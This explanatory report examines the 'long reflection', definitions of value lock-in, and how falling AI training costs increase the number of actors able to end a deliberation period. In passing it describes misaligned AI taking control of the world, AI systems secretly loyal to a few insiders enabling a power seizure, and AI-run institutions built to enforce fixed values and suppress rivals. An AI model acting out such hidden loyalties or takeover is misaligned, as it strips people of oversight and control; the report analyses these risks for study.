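# How falling technology costs change the number of actors able to lock in values

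## What a deliberation period is and what would end it

A deliberation period is a time when humanity reflects on its values and avoids steps that would settle its long-run future. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who have done much to promote the idea, call it the long reflection. They reason that people in the past were often confident and badly wrong about morality, that people alive now are probably wrong about something too, and that future technology could make such mistakes permanent. They conclude that humanity should make itself safe, take its time to think, and only then commit itself to a particular kind of future. The plan fails if anyone with the power to commit everyone else does so before that reflection is finished.

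### The long reflection

Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or a dystopia with no way out. Ord's strategy has three phases, which *What is existential security* quotes from the book: reach existential security, reflect, then achieve humanity's potential. Existential security means that the total risk, added up over all future time, is low, so a small but constant risk does not qualify. At a steady 1% per century, Ord points out, humanity would have another 100 centuries on average before a catastrophe. A reflection of 10,000 years would then have only a 37% chance of reaching its end. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 90%.

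In passages reproduced in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says humanity would use the deliberation period to try to settle which kind of future is best. That might mean finding the moral truth, if there is one, or else the view people would converge on after ideal reflection. If they wouldn't converge, the aim would be the best possible conciliation between the remaining views. MacAskill relies more on history, pointing out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still thought slavery justified. In an interview excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating such questions for 10,000 years, and compared this to a person thinking before choosing a career. The comparison makes the delay look short, since 10,000 years is the same share of a billion-year future as 48 minutes is of an 80,000-hour working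 life.

The proposed lengths range from centuries to millions of years. Ord guessed that "centuries (or more)" would be worth spending. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and the entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, cites the writer Wei Dai's suggestion of "thousands or millions of years". In a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill suggested "perhaps" a million years. These figures are best read as claims about how long a delay would be worth accepting, not as forecasts of how long moral philosophy takes. MacAskill argued that Earth has at least half a billion years left and the stars perhaps a hundred trillion, so even a million years is very little.

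AI may shorten the deliberation period. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post by a writer at the research group Forethought, suggests that reflection with AI assistance might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. The same post says Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal. A plan that needs five years of restraint clearly differs from one that needs five thousand, and much of the disagreement about whether deliberation is realistic may result from people having different lengths in mind.

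Ordinary life would go on during a deliberation period. Ord would postpone only bold and possibly irreversible steps, and only until humanity is confident enough in the broad shape of what it is aiming at. Spreading to the stars is the standard example of such a step. MacAskill gives a less obvious one, in which a society with obedient and very capable AI might tell it to work out what is right and then do it. MacAskill called this "quite a reckless thing to do", though sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths to find. MacAskill would have AI systems supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while humans make the judgments, at least at first.

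Making the world safe and reflecting on it overlap more than the three phases suggest. The EA Forum entry reports critics' objection that nearly eliminating existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance or space, the kind of decisions that reflection was meant to inform. In lines excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, the economist doubts the restraint itself because it would need far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few catastrophes. MacAskill also said in 2018 that events were very unlikely to play out this way.

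In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", an intermediate stage from which a society can be expected to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. His provisional list of requirements for this stage includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. A viatopia without a million years of philosophy would therefore still face the problem of an actor locking in its values early.

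### What counts as lock-in

The usual name for what such an actor would bring about is value lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the definition that MacAskill considers the best available. It has two parts. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a particular time if:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
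- after that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

The probabilities here are what an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. Human extinction is a lock-in event by this test.

*Global* value lock-in is the special case that matters most for deliberation. It occurs when powerful actors, who might previously have adopted any of many different values, all come to hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside that subset. The three authors also count a lock-in that eventually ends, for example when humanity meets aliens after a billion years, as long as it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the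 future is.

Ord's book defines lock-in differently, as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who is able to make a change, which is often hard to determine. For example, if the world's institutions consisted of AI systems designed to dislike a certain reform, it would be unclear whether those systems were unable to carry it out or merely unwilling. A definition based on probability doesn't require an answer to that question.

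MacAskill has a related objection to the term "lock-in". It suggests a state that nobody can escape, but in some of the central cases the people in charge could change course at any time and just won't. It also suggests a society that stops changing, but whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power could shape everything afterwards even if the winner's system of government kept changing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill therefore prefers the title phrase, which covers effects that could easily have gone another way, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably alter the expected value of the future. Lock-in is then a high degree of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp threshold.

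It is hard to say when a deliberation period has ended, for two reasons. First, successful reflection also ends in something like lock-in, because a society that has thought for long enough is unlikely to change its mind. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition does not separate this from a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess. The rash decision is a defection because somebody acts while others are still holding back. Second, lock-in can be gradual. A dominant actor might at first secure only a few decades of stability, then use those decades to secure a few centuries, and decide along the way what exactly to preserve. Such an actor would not need all the technology for permanent control at the start, and others might not notice when the process began.

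### Why AGI might make lock-in feasible

Regimes meant to last forever have generally not lasted. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Rulers who escape invasion still grow old and hand over to people with other ideas. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these sources of change. They define AGI as AI advanced enough that someone could build a system to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Such AI would also be transformative AI, a looser term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

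They first argue that an AI mind, or a digital emulation of a human one, could preserve values more completely than a written constitution. A constitution records only some of what its drafters wanted, and later readers have to guess at the rest, whereas a digital mind could give a verdict on cases that nobody foresaw. The mind is also data, so error correction could keep it exact for millions or even billions of years, and copies in many places would protect it against local accidents.

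An institution needs staff as well as a record of its purpose, and human staff have desires of their own. AGI could do all the work instead, if its makers can get it to pursue the goals they intend. Getting it to do so is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. The three authors suspect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution. If they are wrong and developers keep building more capable systems, misaligned AI will probably take control of the world, which would be little better for deliberation.

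The remaining problem is drift, because a working system has to learn, and learning might change its values. *AGI and Lock-in* lists several remedies. For an important decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system, or several copies that it briefs differently and has debate each other. A majority vote among systems with different histories would cancel out random shifts. The institution could also frequently reset the systems that do routine work. A determined institution could forbid any line of thought that might lead to doubt, even if this meant an end to philosophy. MacAskill's Forethought essay compares the fresh-copy method to Americans summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of going to the Supreme Court, to ask what the Constitution means.

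Finnveden and colleagues call the storage argument solid. They are somewhat less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no strong objection but cannot rule out every source of change. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

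But the case assumes that a large majority of the economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself, so it is dominant from the start. MacAskill considers a smaller actor. He argues that a single country could fix its own values within its borders, and that the result could last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world or could keep a stable share of global power. Neither argument shows that a firm or a small state with AGI could fix everybody else's values. To do that, it would have to become dominant first or find some action that works without dominance.

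### Able, willing and successful actors

An actor can be a state, a company, a smaller group or one person. A defector is an actor that takes a step towards lock-in while others are still holding back. An able actor is one that has the means to end the deliberation period, whether or not it wants to. Deliberation lasts only while every able actor holds back or the rest stop those that don't. Whether it lasts therefore depends on how many able actors there are and how that number changes as technology gets cheaper.

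An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training sets the weights, usually by adjusting them repeatedly using huge amounts of data. Running a model means using the trained weights to produce answers or actions. Each run costs something, but far less than training. Compute is the computing power used for training or running models, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. A developer that releases open weights publishes them so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model without paying for the original training. The frontier consists of the most capable systems at any given time and their developers.

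The number of actors able to end a deliberation period is easily confused with the number willing to end it and the number who would succeed against resistance, which matter just as much. Suppose that thirty actors have the means, but only three want to use them, and other actors would catch two of those three during their preparations. Then thirty are able, three are willing, and one would succeed. A reader who sees only the first number may despair too early, and a reader who sees only the last may overlook how much monitoring was needed to keep it that low.

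Cheaper technology affects these numbers differently. It increases the number of actors able to lock in values more or less directly, because people who already wanted to do so can now afford the means. Lower costs don't change the motives that determine how many are willing, except that an actor that would rather deliberate may still move first if it expects someone else to. Nor do they necessarily increase the number who would succeed against resistance, because those resisting can buy the cheaper technology too.

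## Which acts could end it, and how much capability each needs

The number of actors who could end a deliberation period depends on what they would have to do. Taking over the world requires being stronger than everybody who would fight back, so hardly anyone could do it at any given time. Sending a self-replicating machine to another star requires a certain amount of energy and know-how, and the launch gets no harder if a rival has them too.

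This report calls these two cases dominance acts and fixed-threshold acts, though neither label is standard in the literature. A *dominance act* succeeds only if the actor can overpower or outgrow everyone who would resist. A *fixed-threshold act* succeeds once the actor has a certain level of capability, however capable others are, unless they stop it in time. Resisters can defeat a dominance act by staying strong, but to defeat a fixed-threshold act they have to notice the preparations and intervene, because their strength helps little if they find out afterwards.

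### Four test cases

Seizing world power is the clearest dominance act. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, an institution that wanted to keep that power would need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space, where they could grow into a threat. The strongest actor could do this. In 2022, hardware that probably had at least the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and the paper's authors expect AI systems to eventually far outnumber people. Even one AI guard per person would then use only a small part of the economy's capacity. The second-strongest actor couldn't do the same, because it would have to guard the strongest too.

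An actor might gain world power without a war. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as falls on the Earth. A country or company with a temporary technological lead could use that lead to claim resources in the solar system and then outgrow everyone else. MacAskill also suggests that the project that first controls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, might become something like a world government, since its board would decide what the AI obeys. Even a few people inside such an organisation might be enough if its AI systems were secretly loyal to them. One person could therefore seize world power, but only by capturing an organisation that was already ahead.

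Human extinction is closer to a fixed-threshold act. The perpetrator doesn't have to govern anybody afterwards, or even survive, so its strength relative to other actors makes little difference. The threshold is high because the attack has to reach every group that could rebuild. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, argues that wiping out the species would not be easy even for AI. The threshold isn't entirely fixed, since better vaccines or sealed shelters would raise it. If biotechnology ever gave a small laboratory the means, a small group or a single person could cause extinction.

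Extinction would end humanity's deliberation, but it might not settle what happens to this part of the universe. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle the area.

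The most detailed estimates are for self-replicating space probes. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates what it would take to send them to every galaxy still within reach as the universe expands. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds on arrival. The paper assumes a replicator of 30 grams, with 500 tonnes as an upper limit.

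The energy comes from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which automated factories make out of the planet Mercury. Mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A tenth of the power goes into throwing material into space, and five years later that material is working as new collectors, which beam back power for more mining. Growth is exponential, so Mercury lasts only about 31 years, and most of it disappears in the last four. The launches themselves then take very little time:

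| How the probe slows down | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Energy for all probes | Output of the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours |
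| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ J | 24 minutes |

The times allow for losses, and the number of probes allows for collisions with dust. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would use between 754 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output.

A defector would not need to reach every galaxy. The antimatter total works out to about 3 × 10¹⁸ joules per probe, roughly two days of the world's present energy use. One fission-braked probe takes nearly 5 × 10²⁰ joules, or most of a year's use. A slower probe to a nearby star would need less. In a growing economy, energy needs would therefore not stop a medium-sized state for long. The replicator is harder, and nobody can build one yet. Armstrong and Sandberg treat it as plausible within the next few millennia. MacAskill thinks widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon once AI is rapidly accelerating technology.

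Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could plausibly already set up a small mining operation on Mercury, at great cost. SpaceX is the obvious candidate among private actors. According to a November 2026 podcast summary in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, the company could give the United States around 99% of global launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. A lead of that size might also let the United States keep rivals out of space, which would make settlement a dominance act for everyone else.

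Locking in one country's constitution combines the two kinds. In MacAskill's version, a government trains an AGI to enforce the constitution, then builds all military and police robots so that they obey it and watch for anyone building disloyal ones. The government must be able to overpower its domestic opponents, as most functioning states already can, but needs only enough strength against other countries to avoid conquest or interference. Once reliable AGI is cheap enough, most of the nearly two hundred national governments might be able to do this without being ahead of the others.

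### MacAskill's mechanisms

Most of the mechanisms in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's earlier essay for Forethought, are either technologies that would give people more control over the future or conditions that would leave fewer things to disrupt their plans. MacAskill doesn't count the actors who could lock in values.

| Mechanism | Kind of act | Smallest able actor |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run institution for the whole world | Dominance | The leading state, company or coalition |
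| AI-run institution for one country | Dominance at home, fixed threshold abroad | One government |
| AI-enforced treaty | Fixed threshold | Two governments |
| Immortality | Fixed threshold | One person |
| Designed beings | Fixed threshold | One AI developer, later one parent |
| Self-modification | Fixed threshold | One person |
| Concentration of power | Dominance | The leading state, or a group that controls it |
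| Lasting advantage of defence | A condition, not an act | Anyone holding defensible territory |
| Space settlement | Fixed threshold while space is open | One state or company with launch capacity |

The treaty is a variant of the national constitution. Two countries could agree that all their military and police AI will enforce certain terms, provided each can check what the other's systems are aiming at. That would take a much better understanding of the inside of AI models than anyone has now. MacAskill expects both sides might want such a treaty to avoid the waste of war. It would bind only the parties, but if those were the United States and China, little of the world's power would be outside it.

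Immortality and self-modification are probably the mechanisms that will become cheapest. As an example of immortality, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The regime could have lasted indefinitely if outsiders had left it alone. But copying would not have given Stalin power over Brazil, because immortality only preserves the power a person already has.

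Self-modification is similar. A religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party loyalist might make their preference for the party irrevocable. Billions of people may eventually be able to do this, but each person without power who did would remove only one voice from the debate. Self-modification would threaten the deliberation as a whole if rulers did it, or if social pressure pushed most people into it. MacAskill thinks the second is a real possibility, since a community might expect its members to prove their loyalty by making themselves unable to accept views it abhors.

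It is harder to say how much capability an actor needs to do this by designing beings. Most future minds will probably be artificial, so their makers will choose what those minds want. A dictator could design citizens who approve of the regime, and would then have little need for secret police. The same thing could happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, developers and parents could stop it just by giving the next generation their own opinions. A single developer can do this to its own models, but the effect on the world depends on what share of the world's minds those models become.

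Concentration of power is a dominance act almost by definition. It doesn't fix values immediately, because a dictator could still reflect or hand power back. MacAskill doesn't expect dictators to do either, partly because they don't have to listen to opposing arguments and partly because the people who win power struggles tend to be ruthless. He also thinks AI-driven growth could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

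Most acts that a weak actor could manage thus fix only that actor's own values or territory. The exceptions are causing extinction and settling space. An actor nowhere near dominance could change everyone's future by doing either, so these two deserve most of the attention when technology gets cheaper.

### When an actor locks in only its own share

If defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, conquest, which ended many earlier regimes, would mostly stop. Any actor that could hold its territory could then fix its values there permanently. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, if attacking a defended star system turns out to be very difficult.

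An actor that locks in values only for its own share of the world's resources does not bring about global value lock-in, because the other powerful actors are still undecided. If twenty states each lock in 1% of the world's resources, 80% is still open. The loss grows with each state that does this, but reflection does not fail at any single moment. Such an actor is therefore much less dangerous than one that locks in values for everyone, as long as the shares are small and stay small.

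Small actors may not stay small. If star systems go to whoever arrives first, an actor that leaves early gets a larger share than it had on Earth, and those still deliberating get less. The deliberators could respond by claiming systems themselves and deciding later what to do with them. That might save the deliberation, but it would also be one of the steps that Ord wants to postpone. Other ways of dividing up space, such as an auction, have the same problem, because somebody has to set the rules before the reflection is over. MacAskill adds that later trades and gifts would not undo the effect of the first allocation.

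It is also uncertain whether defenders will keep an advantage over attackers. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until new weapons made them obsolete. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean, whom farming peoples could not reach for thousands of years, until ocean-going ships arrived. A state that locked in its values behind a temporary defensive advantage might eventually lose them to a conqueror, or might conquer others itself. Partial lock-in stays partial only if defenders keep their advantage until there are no more important technologies to discover.

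### Many settlers and no winner

Finnveden and colleagues mention another kind of lock-in. If many independent groups send settlers in different directions, global coordination can become permanently impossible, even if no group dominates or intends this result. This locks in the absence of any institution that could act on what humanity concluded.

Sending probes to distant stars can lock in values because a message to a colony 1,000 light years away takes a millennium to arrive, and the colony may not obey it. In principle, a sender could avoid this by telling its probes to prepare the site and wait. MacAskill describes probes whose machines would build a radio telescope on arrival to receive further instructions. This would keep a single sender's options open, but with fifty senders, the probes would be waiting for fifty sets of instructions, and any agreement among the senders would cover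 only those who had signed it.

Researchers disagree about what the colonies would then do. Assadi describes a possible future in which settlers who put all their resources into spreading further gradually outcompete the rest, until beings whose main goal is to reproduce control the universe. Finnveden and colleagues are less worried about this drift, because a colony with stable, error-corrected values could stay true to its founders over any distance. But the founders disagreed with one another, so faithful copying would preserve their disagreement. Humanity would not get a second chance to choose together under either account.

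A faster probe can sometimes overtake one that was launched earlier. A probe at 80% of light speed takes 1,250 years to reach a star 1,000 light years away, and one at 99% takes 1,010, so the faster probe could leave 200 years later and still arrive first. For a star ten light years away, it would have to leave less than two and a half years after the slower one. Resisters with better technology could therefore still reach distant stars first, while nearby ones would probably go to whoever left early.

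### Hanson's objection: irreversible change with no defector

All these cases assume that somebody does something drastic. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that ordinary life would be enough. The argument has five premises:

1. People make many small local choices, and these often move together, across places and over time.
2. Within a few decades they add up to changes so broad and deep that undoing them would cost an enormous amount, even where it is possible in principle.
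3. Irreversible change of this sort is common.
4. Preventing it for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few disasters such as nuclear war. It would need a real world government.
5. Living under such a government would change people. They would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

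If the first three premises hold, a deliberation period can end even if no one defects. If the last two also hold, trying to prevent this could itself become a lock-in.

History gives the first three some support. Assadi discusses the rise of agriculture, which left early farmers worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. Farming supported more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer or died out. Probably few people would have chosen this, and nobody was in a position to. Assadi calls a future that competition settles in this way an "evolutionary future", and argues that only a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage of defence could prevent one. If that is right, the chance of such a future is at least

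P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong advantage of defence, given neither).

Someone who assigns each of these a probability of one half must accept a chance of at least one in eight, before accounting for the possibility that extinction or an AI takeover comes first.

Defenders of deliberation reply that humanity needs to postpone only a few exceptional steps. In *How to Make the Future Better*, written for Forethought, MacAskill proposes preventing autocracy after AGI, delaying the large-scale use and settlement of space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary, and slowing any very rapid burst of AI progress. Temporary institutions have a precedent in Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, which operated under interim agreements for nine years before definitive ones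 came into force. Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for a limited time.

The reply considerably weakens the fourth premise. A change can be very hard to reverse without settling the long-run future. A city's street plan, for example, is hard to change after fifty years but may not matter after five thousand. Only changes that narrow the range of eventual outcomes count as lock-in, and most ordinary changes probably don't do that. The fifth premise is also much weaker if the world doesn't have to stagnate. In his essay on viatopia for Forethought, MacAskill includes material abundance and technological capability among the things a society should have before it chooses a future, which is hard to reconcile with stagnation.

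But the reply doesn't fully answer Hanson's worry, because competition can change the people who deliberate. Assadi gives the example of digital minds that are easy to copy and alter, and that evolve to be better at their jobs. If such minds later halted competition and chose a future, competition would already have shaped what they wanted. Postponing space settlement would not prevent that.

MacAskill's short list also covers a great deal. Slowing AI progress might involve international limits on how many chips and power stations countries can build, and these are a large part of an industrial economy. The critics in the EA Forum entry think that safety itself requires irreversible decisions, including decisions about altering human minds. The reply works best against the claim that everything must stop. It is much weaker on who would enforce the exceptions, because a ban on one kind of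 launch is only as effective as its control over everyone able to launch, and the number of actors able to launch depends on costs.

### How falling costs change the count

For example, suppose five actors have capabilities of 100, 50, 20, 10 and 1, and a fixed-threshold act needs 50. Two of them can carry it out. If technology becomes five times cheaper for everyone, the same budgets buy capabilities of 500, 250, 100, 50 and 5. Four actors can then carry out the act, although the order and relative strength of the five haven't changed.

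Suppose a dominance act requires an actor to be stronger than all the others combined. Before the change, only the leader qualifies, with 100 against 81. The same is true afterwards, with 500 against 405, because multiplying every capability by the same number doesn't change who is stronger than the rest combined.

The number of actors able to carry out dominance acts changes if cheaper technology also narrows the gap between the leader and its followers. If the second actor reached 400 while the leader stayed at 500, the leader would face a combined 555 and could no longer dominate alone. At first, this would make the world safer from a takeover. But the second actor could now win by joining with the third and fourth, for a total of 550 against 505, whereas no alliance could have won without the leader before the gap narrowed. More actors would have a path to dominance, though none would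 have achieved it yet. Falling costs therefore make more actors capable of dominance acts only where followers gain on the leader. Whether they do in AI is an empirical question about how performance depends on spending.

The number of actors able to perform a fixed-threshold act, such as launching a probe, can keep rising even if the leader keeps its whole advantage. The number able to cause extinction is less certain to rise, because vaccines and shelters also get cheaper. It will rise only if the means of attack improve faster than the means of surviving an attack.

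## How fast the cost of a given AI capability falls

More actors can carry out a fixed-threshold act when the AI it requires gets cheaper, but the costs of training a model and of using it fall at different speeds. Most people pay only for use, by renting access to somebody else's model. A defector may not want to rent, because the developer can monitor customers and cut them off. An actor that trains its own model avoids this. The cost of training therefore has more effect on how many actors can carry out the act, at least while they can't get the weights from somebody else.

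### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes falling training costs to chips that do more operations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

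The two sources roughly account for that fall. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is a 4-fold gain over the four years. Better algorithms halved the operations needed for this task every nine months, a reduction of about 40-fold over the same four years, so they account for most of the saving. Together the two imply a 160-fold fall in cost, while the actual fall was at least 200-fold.

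The model that Pilz and colleagues build from this has two steps. An actor invests *i* dollars in training. The function *f_h*, hardware price performance, converts the dollars into a compute budget *b*, counted in operations. The function *f_a*, algorithmic efficiency, converts the operations into performance *p*, such as accuracy on a test:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so the same investment *i* buys higher performance *p* next year than it does today. This is the *performance effect*, and the *access effect* follows from it. Suppose an investment of *i** is just enough to reach performance *p** today. Next year, *i** will buy better performance than *p**. Since performance rises with spending, a smaller investment will then be enough to reach *p**, and more actors can afford it.

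In the simplest case, a dollar buys *h* times as many operations as it did a year ago, and algorithms need 1/*a* as many to reach the same performance. The cost of any given level of performance then falls by a factor of *a* × *h*. With *h* = 1.4 and *a* = 2.8, the factor is about 3.9, so an actor with $10 million can train a model that cost $39 million the year before, and an actor with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $3.9 billion. Researchers often express the algorithmic part as *effective compute*, which is the actual number of operations multiplied by *a*.

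### Three actors and one capability

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as ordinary companies that build AI tools, have moderate budgets. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collectives. In the example, a hypothetical "Capability X" appears once a model passes a certain level of performance.

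At first, nobody can reach the level needed for Capability X. After one round of efficiency gains, the large investor reaches it, and for a while is the only one with the capability. The secondary actor reaches it after a second round, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor has moved on to a much higher level, where it may have found capabilities that nobody else has.

If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, an actor whose budget is *R* times smaller than the leader's reaches it ln *R* / ln *g* years later. The example has no dollar amounts, so suppose the large investor has $1 billion, the secondary actor $10 million and the individual $10,000. If *g* is 3.9, the secondary actor gets Capability X 3.4 years after the large investor, and the individual gets it 8.5 years after. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of *R*, even an enormous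 difference in budgets delays an actor by only a few years.

This holds only if budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and actors use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Companies' investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers. Those developers have also become secretive. OpenAI published the architecture and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now reach small developers late, through staff changing jobs, leaks or independent discovery. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which they can probably use for less than outside customers pay. An actor without these advantages would have to wait longer than the formula implies, unless it could get a finished model from someone else.

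### The cost of training now

Hardware costs seem to be falling at about the same rate as before. The blog IP Carrier (2025), citing Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2025, gives a fall of 30% a year. At that rate, a dollar again buys about 1.4 times as much hardware each year, or twice as much every two years.

The algorithmic rate is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that nearly agree. The research group Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a set performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got about threefold by taking the falling price of running open models and dividing out the part due to cheaper hardware, so their figure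 is only indirect evidence about training.

Newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. His guess includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions, which earlier estimates mostly leave out. Ho isn't very attached to the number, and the error bars on existing estimates for the first stage of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

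The data are poor because developers often keep their training compute secret and models max out most benchmarks too quickly to show a long trend. The statistics have problems too. One of Ho's papers assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, showed that this could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. A single comparison may be easier to trust. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did, but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

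MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate. For each capability level, it fits a line to the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least training compute. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thinks 60× per year is too high but 3× is too low. "Catch-up" progress means progress in reproducing what somebody has already done. This is the right measure for fixed-threshold acts, which don't require the best model in the world.

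Catch-up may be so fast partly because of better training data, including data that larger models produce. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute. But this required BERT to be trained first, so if the largest developers stopped training bigger models, these savings might gradually disappear.

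### What a frontier model costs to train

The price of a given capability can fall while the price of being at the frontier rises. According to Pilz and colleagues, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023. But two years after GPT-3's release, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, a 3.2-fold fall per year.

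Good figures for 2026 exist for a whole company's spending, but not for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. These budgets also cover experiments and serving customers, so the final training run of any one model must cost much less. If a run took 5% of Anthropic's yearly spending, which is only a guess, it would cost $2 billion. A price in the low billions would still exclude nearly everyone except large states and the richest companies.

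### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Researchers measure an improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. An improvement is scale-dependent if this gain changes with the size of the run, and scale-independent if it doesn't.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper discussed in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, tried to measure how much compute better algorithms save at different scales of training. The most important case is the Transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The Transformer's gain was about 6-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, 28-fold at 10¹⁷ and, by extrapolation, about 91-fold at the scale its inventors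 used in 2017. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, makes almost no difference at 10²⁰ operations but saves tenfold or more at the frontier. Improvements whose gains don't depend on scale added much less. One bundle of them should have saved 3.5-fold in theory but saved 1.3-fold in practice.

The paper estimates that between 2017 and 2025, these improvements made training about 21,400 times as efficient for a developer whose training runs grew along with the frontier, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. For a developer whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, training became only 155 times as efficient, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of this smaller gain came from switching to the Transformer, which a developer can do only once.

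A small developer therefore gets less of the performance effect than Pilz and colleagues' simple model implies. The access effect may be weaker too. Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from a few old inventions that become more effective as training runs get larger, and those gains don't lower the cost of a capability that a smaller run could already produce. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 13 months, which is 1.9-fold a year, and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, the cost of a capability falls about 2.7-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold.

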